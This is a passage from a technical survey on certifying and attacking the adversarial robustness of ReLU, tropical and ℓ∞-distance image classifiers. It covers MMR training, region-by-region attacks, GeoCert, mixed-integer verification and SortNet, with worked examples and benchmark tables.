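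Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) prove in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* that the smaller of d_B and d_D is a certificate. If the edge of the region is nearer, the network stays affine up to distance d_B and no tie occurs within that distance. If the decision boundary is nearer, the nearest tie lies inside the region, where the formula is exact, so d_D is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. This exact result does not account for the limits on pixel values. If the nearest tie has a pixel below 0 or above 1, d_D is still a valid certificate, but the smallest adversarial perturbation that keeps every pixel within those limits may be larger.

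The two-neuron network from the introduction, f = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) − 0.1, is an example. All distances in the table are in ℓ∞.

| Point | Active neurons | f | d_B (edge) | d_D (decision boundary) | Guaranteed | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | first | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10, exact | 0.10 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | both | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| (0.4, 0.5) | none | −0.1 | 0.05 | infinite | 0.05 | 0.10 |

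At (0.5, 0.2) the gradient of f is (1, −1), whose dual norm is 2, so d_D is 0.2 / 2 = 0.10, and moving to (0.4, 0.3) reaches the decision boundary. At (0.8, 0.5) the formula for the decision boundary happens to be right, but the region ends earlier, so the theorem guarantees only 0.15. At (0.4, 0.5) the score is constant, so PGD without a random start never moves, and d_D is infinite although the decision boundary is only 0.10 away. A large d_D is therefore evidence of robustness only if the region is also large.

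In ordinary networks the linear regions are far too small for this to help. Croce and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs in the usual way and counted how often an input was closer in ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary than to the edge of its linear region. This happened for 0.02% of MNIST test digits and 1.12% of images in a German traffic sign dataset.

### The margin regulariser

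Croce and colleagues therefore enlarge both distances during training. Their regulariser, MMR, which Pasque and colleagues used as a baseline, adds a penalty for each training image:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

The edge penalty is zero beyond a distance of γ_B, and the decision boundary penalty is zero beyond γ_D. The signed distance d_D is negative if the network misclassifies the image, so misclassified images always incur a penalty. With both constants at 0.15, the point (0.5, 0.2) has a penalty of 0 for the edge and 1/3 for the decision boundary. The point (0.4, 0.5) has a penalty of 2/3 for the edge and 0 for the decision boundary, so it would incur no penalty without the edge term.

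In practice, the method averages the penalty over several of the nearest edges and decision boundaries, so that each update moves more of them. As training proceeds, it includes fewer of them in the average. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus λ times the penalty, so a larger λ puts more weight on the two distances.

The table gives results for small convolutional networks with ℓ∞ budgets. "Not certified" is the share of test images for which no method proved robustness, so the true error lies between the last two columns. Wong and Kolter's method trains on a provable bound on the worst-case loss.

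| Dataset and budget | Training | Error without attack | Error under attack | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Normal | 0.91% | 74.0% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.82% | 3.0% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 1.26% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | MMR | 1.65% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | MMR and adversarial | 1.19% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 24.63% | 91.0% | 100% |
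| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 27.04% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wong and Kolter | 38.91% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MMR | 34.61% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MMR and adversarial | 35.38% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

For the MNIST network trained with MMR and adversarial examples, the last two columns match, so its error on the 1,000 digits tested is 3.6% and no future attack within that budget can raise it. The adversarially trained network did slightly better under attack, but these results don't establish whether its true error is 3% or much higher.

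These networks are also provably more robust than the normally trained ones. On CIFAR-10, at most 54.2% of images are vulnerable after MMR with adversarial training, compared with at least 91.0% after normal training.

The certificates came mostly from other verification methods, because the single-region bound was slightly weaker. MMR still helped those methods by pushing the edges of regions away from an image, so that more ReLUs keep the same state nearby and a verifier has fewer cases to consider. With a limit of two minutes per digit, an exact solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 digits for a normally trained network, so it timed out on nearly all of them. For networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the digits.

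Adding MMR and adversarial training raised the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 24.63% to 35.38%, for a perturbation budget of 2/255, only a quarter of the usual 8/255. On MNIST, the error rose by just 0.28 percentage points. The MMR network in the 2024 tropical experiments was probably not a good example of the method. SPSA raised its error to 12.54% at the same MNIST budget, more than twice the 6.0% upper bound that Croce and colleagues proved for their own MMR network.

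### Whether wider regions make a network more robust

Sotoudeh and Thakur found fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attacks, but left open whether having fewer pieces caused the robustness. Croce and colleagues provide evidence on this question because they also trained fully connected networks without the edge term. The table compares average ℓ2 distances on 1,000 test images, with lower bounds from a verifier and upper bounds from the CW attack.

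| Dataset | Hidden layers | Both terms: lower to upper bound | Decision-boundary term only: lower to upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.69 to 1.69 | 0.35 to 1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.48 to 1.48 | 0.20 to 1.62 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 0.69 to 0.69 | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.50 to 0.85 | 0.31 to 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.68 to 1.18 | 0.13 to 1.15 |

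The edge term raised the provable distance every time, sometimes by a factor of five. Its effect on the distance found with the CW attack was mixed. On traffic signs, the networks trained with both terms are clearly more robust, since their lower bounds exceed the upper bounds of the others. On the other two datasets, the main gain may be that robustness became easier to prove.

A linear classifier is the extreme case because it has a single region of infinite size, yet the fast gradient sign method easily fooled the one that separated 3s from 7s. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) make the same distinction in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. They point out that a stable gradient can still be large, and that a large gradient makes an adversarial example easier to find. They widen regions to keep gradients stable, so that people can use gradients to explain a network's predictions.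 Their penalty uses a smoother form of the same ℓ2 distance to the edge, and by sampling part of the computation they can apply it to residual networks with colour images of 299 × 299 pixels.

### Certificates for several norms at once

A certificate for one norm usually guarantees little robustness in another. If no ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.1 changes an MNIST prediction, then no ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.1 does either, because no pixel can change by more than the ℓ2 size. But the 2024 tests allowed ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 2.8, which is 28 times as large. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) extends the approach to train piecewise-affine networks for all ℓp norms together. It tests the method on four datasets and claims the first networks with non-trivial provable robustness in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ at the same time.

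Certificates for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations can together guarantee a much larger ℓ2 radius than either does alone, because the part of a linear region that the network assigns to one class is convex. If this part contains two points, it also contains the segment between them. Suppose it contains every perturbation of a 784-pixel image with ℓ1 size up to 1 or ℓ∞ size up to 0.1. The ℓ1 certificate alone guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 1/28, or about 0.036, and the ℓ∞ certificate alone guarantees 0.1. By convexity, the part also contains every weighted average of these perturbations, which includes every ℓ2 perturbation up to about 0.32.

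### Measuring the error of an attack

Exact distances also show how close an attack comes to the smallest possible perturbation, at least for a network where they can be computed on most inputs. For a traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, trained with MMR, Croce and colleagues computed the smallest ℓ2 perturbation for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. They ran CW on the same images, and the perturbations it found were at least 10% larger than the minimum on 2,330 of them, at least 20% larger on 1,145, and 235% larger in the worst case. Computing the exact distances took 1,701 seconds, and CW took 16,327.

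CW considerably overestimated the distance for roughly one image in five, even though this network had an ordinary ReLU layer, wide linear regions and no component meant to hinder an attacker. The check works only where regions are wide enough. For convolutional networks trained with MMR, the decision boundary was nearer than the region's edge for at most 0.09% of images, so finding almost all exact distances requires searching beyond the first region.

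### Attacking region by region

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, solve a separate problem in each region they visit. They look for the smallest perturbation δ such that

- x + δ lies in the chosen region,
- every pixel stays within its allowed range, and
- some rival class scores at least as high as the predicted class.

Once the attacker fixes the region and the rival class, the conditions on the perturbation are linear. Minimising the perturbation's ℓ1 or ℓ∞ size is then a linear program, and minimising its ℓ2 size is a convex quadratic program. Standard methods can find a global minimum for both. Solving these programs for every region would give the exact distance to the decision boundary, but there are far too many regions to do this.

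Croce and Hein's attack picks random points near the best adversarial examples found so far and solves the problem in the regions that contain those points. It alternates between a wide search around several candidates and a narrow search around the best one. They explain that moving along the decision boundary from each region to the next fails because the best point in a region usually lies where many of its edges meet, so a huge number of regions touch that point.

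This avoids the trap at (0.4, 0.5) in the two-neuron network. The region of the original point contains no boundary, but if the attacker tries the region where only the first neuron is active, the problem is to minimise the length of δ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The solution is (0.5, 0.4), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.14, which is the true minimum. The zero gradient at the starting point doesn't affect this calculation.

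Croce and Hein first tested the attack on two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden neurons, for which an exact solver could find the optimum. The attack matched the optimum on all 50 digits for both networks. CW's perturbations were on average 2.7% larger than the optimum for one network and 6.9% larger for the other, and up to 45% larger for individual digits.

Croce and Hein then attacked 18 fully connected networks with up to 10,240 hidden neurons. On 16 of them, CW's perturbations were 1.3% to 9.0% larger on average than the region attack's. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, however, CW found a perturbation less than half as large as the region attack's for at least one digit. When Croce and Hein repeated their attack on the 79 digits where CW had done better by more than 5%, it beat CW on 24 of them after seven runs, and the average was still improving.

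### The larger networks of 2019

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, made the ℓ2 version fast enough for convolutional and residual networks. Describing one region of a network with N neurons and d inputs takes an N × d matrix. Their solver uses only this matrix's products with vectors, which ordinary forward and backward passes compute, so it never has to build the matrix. It also keeps a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation in the region, and stops once that bound exceeds the size of the smallest one found so far in any region.

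The attack starts from training images of other classes. For each one, it runs a binary search along the line to the image being attacked to find a point on the decision boundary. It then tries up to 400 or 500 linear regions from there, working back towards the attacked image, which may sit in a flat region.

The largest gain was on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and published as a challenge. The table gives the network's robust accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations on 500 digits.

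| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 10,000 restarts | CW, 100,000 steps | DeepFool | Region by region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |

DeepFool is a fast attack that repeatedly steps towards the decision boundary estimated from the current gradient. At a budget of 2.0, the network seemed to classify more than half the digits robustly under the best gradient attack, but the true figure is at most 3.2%, compared with 0.2% for a normally trained network. Ten thousand restarts did not correct this overestimate. The result does not affect the network's ℓ∞ robustness, but it shows strong gradient masking in ℓ2 in a network of ordinary convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling.

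The same happened with a network trained with MMR and adversarial examples to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, its robust accuracy was 27.0% under PGD, 41.2% under CW and 4.8% under the region attack. This is another reason to distrust the ℓ2 PGD result for the 2024 MMR network.

On CIFAR-10 the region attack made much less difference. CW was slightly better on average, and the region attack was never more than 1.4 points behind the best method. The smaller CIFAR-10 networks were easy to fool, so weaker attacks may already have been close to optimal. Croce and colleagues also attacked residual networks with 2,883,593 units, and there the region attack performed about as well as PGD with 1,000 restarts. The region attack was also slower. On one GPU, it took 150 hours for 500 images, compared with 55 hours for CW and 18 hours for PGD at a single budget.

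In all the main tests, the robust accuracy measured with the region attack was at most 5 percentage points above the lowest found by any attack. In their worst cases, PGD with 10,000 restarts gave a robust accuracy 50.4 points above the lowest, and CW with 100,000 steps gave one 61.2 points above. The region attack is therefore most useful for checking networks whose gradients may be misleading, which is the main suspicion about the tropical layer.

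### Moving the boundary instead of the image

In *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) use tropical geometry for a different attack. They study networks with one hidden ReLU layer and relate the pieces of the decision boundary to the edges of a polytope built from the network's weights. Changing the weights changes the polytope and moves the boundary. Their attack searches for a small change to the first layer that would put a fixed image on the other side of the boundary, then converts this into a change to the image.

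Let A be the first layer's weight matrix, ξ a change to it, x₀ the image and η a change to the image. The first layer receives the same effect from both changes when

Aη = ξx₀,

because (A + ξ)x₀ then equals A(x₀ + η), and the later layers see identical numbers. In the two-neuron network, moving the input from (0.4, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.3) raises the first neuron's weighted sum by 0.4 and leaves the second unchanged. Keeping the input fixed and changing the first neuron's weights from (1, −1) to (2, −1) has the same effect. Either way f becomes 0.2 and the answer changes to class B.

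The attack searches for η and ξ together, minimising the change to the image plus a term for the change to the polytope. Both the altered image and the altered weights must produce the target class, the equation above must hold, and both changes must stay within a size limit. For one hidden layer, the polytope term is a sum of squared weight changes, in which neurons with large output weights count for more.

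On MNIST, Alfarra and colleagues altered digits so that the network assigned them to chosen wrong classes. For example, it classified altered versions of a 9 as an 8, 4, 3, 2 or 1. In some cases no pixel changed by more than 0.1. They say they don't mean to compete with the best attacks.

The reformulation also can't reveal adversarial examples that a perfect direct search would miss. Any change to a non-zero image has a matching change to the weights, so the set of adversarial images is the same. The reformulation might change how easily an optimiser finds them, but the MNIST examples don't test that. The attack's name could also mislead readers, because the attack uses tropical geometry to describe an ordinary ReLU network and is unrelated to the tropical distances in the 2024 defence.

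### Searching outwards for the exact distance

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that visits linear regions in order of their distance from the input. Unlike random sampling of regions, GeoCert can prove that it has found the nearest adversarial example. It relies on the fact that neighbouring regions meet along complete shared faces. A face with one dimension fewer than the input space has exactly one region on the other side, and for almost all weights, crossing it switches exactly one ReLU. This avoids the difficulty that Croce and Hein met at corners, where many regions touch.

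The algorithm works as follows.

1. Find the region that contains the image and compute the distance from the image to each of its faces. Put the faces in a queue with the nearest first.
2. Take the nearest face from the queue. If it is part of the decision boundary, stop, because its distance is the exact answer.
3. Otherwise, cross the face. If the region behind it is new, compute the distances to its faces and add them to the queue.
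4. Return to step 2.

In the two-neuron network, suppose the image is again (0.4, 0.5) and we measure distance in ℓ2. The two edges of its region are both 0.07 away. The two regions behind them each contain a piece of the decision boundary at distance 0.14. But each also has an edge at distance 0.10 that leads to the region where both neurons are active, so the search must explore that region first. The decision boundary there is 0.15 away. The nearest face left in the queue is now a piece of the decision boundary at 0.14, so the search stops.

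The distance to the nearest face in the queue is always a valid certificate, because the search has already ruled out any closer adversarial example. In the example, the certificate grows from 0.07 to 0.10 and then to the exact distance of 0.14. A user who runs out of time can keep the last value. If the search has covered only one region, that value is the bound of Croce and colleagues.

GeoCert solves a separate optimisation problem for each distance, and a region can have as many faces as the network has ReLUs. To reduce this work, Jordan and colleagues first run an attack or another method that gives an upper limit on the distance, then ignore every ReLU that provably keeps its state within that limit. They also use Lipschitz bounds to steer the search towards the decision boundary. The number of regions can still grow exponentially, so the algorithm has no useful guarantee on its running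 time.

### Encoding the whole network

A complete verifier, meaning one that always reaches the exact answer if it has enough time, can also avoid listing regions one by one. A common method is mixed-integer programming, which optimises under linear conditions while restricting some variables to whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU receives z and outputs h, and we know that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Let a be a variable that may only be 0 or 1. The four conditions

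h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u · a,  h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

then force h to equal max(z, 0). With a = 1 they give h = z, and with a = 0 they give h = 0. A ReLU that can't change state within the budget needs no such variable. Each remaining ReLU can double the number of cases, although a good solver rules out most combinations without trying them. This explains why MMR cut the solver's time so sharply.

Jordan and colleagues describe mixed-integer verifiers as able to handle reasonably small MNIST networks, and solvers based on formal logic as working only for ℓ∞. These were the limits in 2019, and current verifiers may handle larger networks. In experiments by Croce and colleagues, the mixed-integer solver was effective for ℓ∞ but reached its two-minute limit on almost every image for ℓ2, where the size of the perturbation is quadratic.

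### How a tropical layer would fit in

These methods can also apply to other piecewise-linear units, such as max-pooling and maxout, which Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) list in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. The region attack of 2019 already covers max-pooling by recording which input to each pool is the largest and adding linear conditions that keep it the largest.

A tropical layer adds two sets of conditions for each class centre. With 64 features, 63 conditions fix which feature exceeds the centre's coordinate by the most, and another 63 fix which exceeds it by the least. Ten classes therefore add 1,260 conditions. When these hold, all ten tropical distances and the margins are affine functions of the pixels, so the formulas for d_B and d_D apply unchanged.

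A region attack would get past the flat zones that stopped CW. Take the earlier example with features (−5, 5, 0), the correct centre at (0, 0, 0) and a wrong one at (1, 0.5, 0), and suppose the attacker can change all three features directly. In the region that contains the decision boundary, the margin is 0.5 − x₁ + x₃, which reaches zero when x₁ − x₃ = 0.5. That difference starts at −5, so it has to grow by 5.5. The smallest ℓ∞ change that achieves this raises x₁ and lowers x₃ by 2.75 each. An attack that starts from an image of the wrong class and works backwards can reach this region without crossing the flat zone.

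Mixed-integer programming also needs less for a tropical layer than one might expect. To prove that no perturbation within the budget makes a rival centre as close as the correct one, the solver looks for features x with

distance to rival centre ≤ distance to correct centre.

The left side must be small, which can be expressed with linear conditions on two numbers, p and q. p must be at least every difference between x and the rival centre, q must be at most every difference, and p − q is used as the distance. The right side must be large, so the solver has to choose which two features determine it. One binary variable per feature for the maximum and one for the minimum is enough, which makes 128 binary variables for each rival class. The trainable biases in the 2024 code only add constants.

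The 2024 MNIST network and the 2025 ModifiedLeNet5 are plausible candidates for the region attack because they are small. The other 2025 network, LeNet5, has no linear regions because it uses tanh activations, so these methods can't be applied to it exactly. The fast 2019 solver handles only ℓ2, so testing the tropical network's better results, which are in ℓ∞, would require a comparable solver for linear programs.

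A certificate would be harder to obtain than a better attack. Most of the integer variables come from the base network's ReLUs, and Pasque and colleagues trained that network without any incentive to keep them stable. The exact solver timed out on nearly every digit for an ordinary network trained this way, and changing the last layer would not remove that difficulty. Training the base with the edge term of MMR might remove it, with some loss of accuracy.

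## Networks built from ℓ∞ distances and sorting

Ordinary networks are hard to certify after training because their layers can magnify a small change in the pixels many times. A designer can avoid this by using only layers that can't magnify a change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such designs, explains that a certificate then takes only the single forward pass that classifies the image. These networks are the best argument for architecture as a defence, because their guarantees don't depend on how hard anyone has attacked them.

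### A neuron that measures distance

For ℓ∞ perturbations, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the usual neuron with

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

The ℓ∞-distance neuron in Bohang Zhang's work subtracts a weight vector w from its input, takes the largest absolute difference and adds a bias b. (This is not the Zhang of the 2018 theorem on tropical rational functions.) The neuron needs no activation function because the distance is already nonlinear. It is also piecewise linear. Except at ties, only the input coordinate with the largest difference affects the output locally, with a slope of +1 or −1.

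The last layer has one neuron per class, and the network predicts the class with the smallest output. If the biases are ignored, it picks the class with the nearest centre, as the tropical layer does. The two layers use closely related distances. If the differences between features and centre are (−2, 4, 0), the tropical distance is 6, the largest difference minus the smallest, and the ℓ∞ distance is 4, the largest absolute difference.

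The robustness guarantee comes from a short argument about how a change passes through the network.

1. Suppose no input to a neuron changes by more than t. Each |xᵢ − wᵢ| then changes by at most t, and so does the largest of them. The neuron's output therefore changes by at most t.
2. This holds for every neuron in the layer, so no input to the next layer changes by more than t.
3. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that no output of the network changes by more than t, however deep or wide the network is.

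The whole network, from the pixels to the class scores, is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. The argument fails for Euclidean distances. If 100 neurons each change by t, the layer's output changes by t in ℓ∞ but by 10t in ℓ2, so in ℓ2 the next layer starts from a larger change.

Each class score is the negative of the corresponding output, and the margin m is the gap between the two highest scores. A perturbation of size ε lowers the highest score by at most ε and raises any other by at most ε, so the gap is still at least m − 2ε. The prediction therefore can't change while ε is below m/2.

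A network with two input pixels and two layers shows the calculation. Its two hidden neurons have weight vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), the class centres are (0.4, 0.8) for A and (0.8, 0.4) for B, and all biases are zero.

| Image | Hidden layer | Distance to A | Distance to B | Margin | Certified radius | True distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
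| (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For pixel values between 0 and 1, the decision boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The certificate is exact for the first image, since raising both pixels by 0.2 gives (0.4, 0.6), where the classes tie. For the second image, the certificate is smaller than the actual distance to the boundary, which is 0.3.

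### What weight limits rule out

A more obvious design keeps ordinary neurons and limits their weights. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1, and the activation is 1-Lipschitz, as ReLU is, the network is also 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. Such networks had given poor certificates even on MNIST. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to simple logical functions.

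One example task is to decide whether an image of d black or white pixels contains any white pixels. The dataset contains the all-black image and the d images with exactly one white pixel. Any two of these are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a nearest-neighbour classifier has a certified radius of 0.5 around each. A network with limited weights has a far smaller certified radius.

1. Start from the black image, turn one pixel white and record how much each neuron's output changes. Do this for each of the d pixels, always starting from black.
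2. Turning pixel i white changes a first-layer neuron by at most |wᵢ|. Over all d trials, its changes therefore add up to at most 1.
3. A neuron in the next layer combines these outputs with weights that again add up to at most 1, so its changes over the d trials also total at most 1. The same holds for every later layer and for the two class scores.
4. The changes in the two scores together total at most 2, so in at least one trial the scores change by no more than 2/d combined.
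5. In that trial the answer has to flip. The gap between the scores must go from the black image's margin on one side to the other image's margin on the other, so these two margins add up to at most 2/d. One of them is at most 1/d, which certifies a radius of at most 1/(2d).

For 784 pixels the limit is about 0.0006, whereas the usual budgets on MNIST are 0.1 and 0.3. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant function that depends only on the number of white pixels, such as "all pixels are white" or "most pixels are white". The theorem sets no limit for MNIST itself, because it is about datasets built to be difficult, and real digits differ in many pixels at once.

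Taking the maximum of the pixels solves the task. The maximum changes by 1 in every trial, a total of d, but it is still 1-Lipschitz. An ℓ∞-distance neuron with zero weights and zero bias computes it, because pixel values are never negative. The maximum is one of the order statistics, which are the largest entry of a list, the second largest and so on. Zhang and colleagues show that a network with limited weights can't approximate them well. For inputs between 0 and 1, its worst-case error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d), while always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2. A two-layer ℓ∞-distance network can reproduce every order statistic and every Boolean function exactly.

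The 2021 paper had already shown that ℓ∞-distance networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded domain, with layers only two neurons wider than the input. The proof places a pyramid at every point of a fine grid, with its peak at the height of the target function and sides that fall with slope 1. The function can't fall any faster, so no pyramid rises above it, and the maximum of all the pyramids approximates it closely from below. But the construction handles the grid points one after another, and in 784 dimensions there are far too many for a practical network, so we can conclude little from the proof about networks of practical size.

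An earlier architecture, GroupSort, limits its weights and sorts neuron outputs in groups between layers. The practical version, MaxMin, sorts them in pairs. It needs more than ten layers to approximate the maximum of 784 pixels, but researchers had trained it with at most four. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given budget. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, MaxMin's certified accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 92.64% for the first ℓ∞-distance network. The 2022 paper attributes this gap to depth, while the 2021 paper suggested that the computationally intensive step that keeps MaxMin's weights within their limit might be the cause, and both may contribute.

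### Sorting in every neuron

An ℓ∞-distance neuron uses only the largest difference. SortNet, the network that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses all of them. Each neuron adds its own bias to every input, applies an activation σ, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum:

u(x) = w₁ · (largest) + w₂ · (second largest) + …,  with |w₁| + |w₂| + … ≤ 1.

If no entry of a list changes by more than t, then each order statistic (the largest entry, the second largest and so on) also changes by at most t. The weighted sum therefore changes by at most t, and the m/2 certificate still holds. The formula reduces to the ℓ∞-distance neuron when σ is the absolute value and all the weight is on the largest entry.

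Sorting thousands of values in every neuron would be slow, so the practical version fixes the weights at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. With ρ = 0.3, the first three are 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063. For the sorted values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the neuron outputs 0.56 + 0.126 + 0.0063, or about 0.69.

During training, the network avoids sorting by dropping each value at random with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest. With ρ = 0.3, the largest value is kept with probability 0.7. The second largest becomes the maximum only if it is kept and the largest is dropped, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The average result therefore equals the weighted sum. At test time, Zhang and colleagues use only the ten largest values, since the remaining weights are negligible.

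On CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.3 typically gave the highest certified accuracy, often more than five points higher than the same training method gave with ρ = 0, which uses the maximum alone.

### Training with a relaxed norm

The maximum makes these neurons expressive but hard to train. The gradient of an ℓ∞ distance has a single non-zero entry, so most weights receive no signal. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 2021 network directly, less than 1% of its parameters changed in a full pass through the data.

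Their remedy is to start with a different norm. During training, each neuron computes the ℓp distance

(|x₁ − w₁|ᵖ + |x₂ − w₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p),

which approaches the ℓ∞ distance as p grows. With differences of 0.8 and 0.6 and p = 8, the distance is about 0.81 and its slopes for the two entries are 0.92 and 0.12, so the smaller difference still gets a usable gradient. At p = 1,000 its slope is practically zero. Training starts at p = 8, raises p gradually to 1,000 and finishes with the true maximum. The 1-Lipschitz guarantee applies only once the network uses the maximum.

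On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the relaxed norm raised certified accuracy from 7.02% to 32.56%. Zhang and colleagues also changed batch normalisation, which normally shifts and rescales each neuron's output. They kept only the shift because rescaling would alter the Lipschitz constant. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights, lowered certified accuracy, so they replaced it with a version suited to the ℓp norm.

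Training was still the main limitation. Later in 2021, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) raised certified accuracy from 33.30% to 40.06% by improving the training of the same kind of network. Training SortNet on CIFAR-10 took 3,000 passes through the data at 14 seconds each, or nearly 12 hours on one graphics card.

### Accuracy up to 2022

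The table gives percentages from the 2022 paper. The ℓ∞-distance rows use the improved training. "With head" means a small ordinary two-layer network sits on top of the SortNet layers. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, and both use images of 64 × 64 pixels here.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | No attack | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ℓ∞-distance | 98.93 | 98.03 | 97.95 |
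| MNIST, 0.1 | SortNet | 99.01 | 98.21 | 98.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | ℓ∞-distance | 98.56 | 94.73 | 93.20 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SortNet | 98.46 | 94.64 | 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ℓ∞-distance | 60.61 | 54.28 | 54.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet with head | 67.72 | 57.83 | 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ℓ∞-distance | 54.30 | 41.84 | 40.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 41.50 | 40.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SortNet with head | 25.69 | 21.57 | 18.18 |
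| ImageNet, 1/255 | SortNet with head | 14.79 | 11.93 | 9.54 |

For SortNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the true robust accuracy lies between 40.39% and 41.50%. PGD might be a poor attack on a network with such sparse gradients, but a better attack could lower the measured accuracy by at most 1.11 points. When PGD fails on this network, the decision boundary is therefore almost always more than 8/255 away.

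SortNet's figures come from the best of eight training runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the median run reached 40.08%, almost equal to the ℓ∞-distance network's 40.06%, so sorting brought no clear gain at that budget. Sorting did help at 2/255, where the version with a head reached a median of 56.47%.

The head is an ordinary network without weight limits, but the certificate still works. If the pixels change by at most ε, the features entering the head also change by at most ε. Zhang and colleagues then use interval bound propagation (IBP) to compute lower and upper bounds on the value of each neuron in the head. Over two layers, these bounds stay tight enough to be useful.

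Other methods were already competitive for small perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a certified training method called COLT reached 60.5%, but checking the test set took about 100,000 seconds, compared with 8 for SortNet. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, reached 62.6%, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. At 8/255, COLT fell to 27.5% and randomised smoothing to 25.2%.

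SortNet trades accuracy on unaltered images for its certificates. At the 8/255 setting, it correctly classifies 55% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks had reached 95% years earlier. Part of the loss may come from its lack of convolutions, which most image classifiers use. Zhang and colleagues suggest convolutional versions as future work.

### The best certificates of 2025 and 2026

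ReLU networks have since overtaken SortNet at small perturbation budgets. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains them with a loss that combines adversarial examples with IBP bounds. Each network also learns to imitate the features of a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network of the same shape. After training, a verifier runs for up to 600 seconds on each image. The table compares De Palma's averages over six runs with SortNet's best results from 2022, in per cent.

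| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | SortNet, no attack | SortNet, certified | De Palma, no attack | De Palma, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 | 56.94 | 81.59 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 | 40.39 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 | 18.18 | 43.86 | 27.61 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 14.79 | 9.54 | 28.62 | 14.12 |

At 8/255, the four-year-old SortNet is still more than five points ahead. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at such budgets, and describes SortNet as the best of the 1-Lipschitz architectures for ℓ∞. De Palma also notes that training on additional generated images improves these architectures, so SortNet's 40.39% may no longer be the highest.

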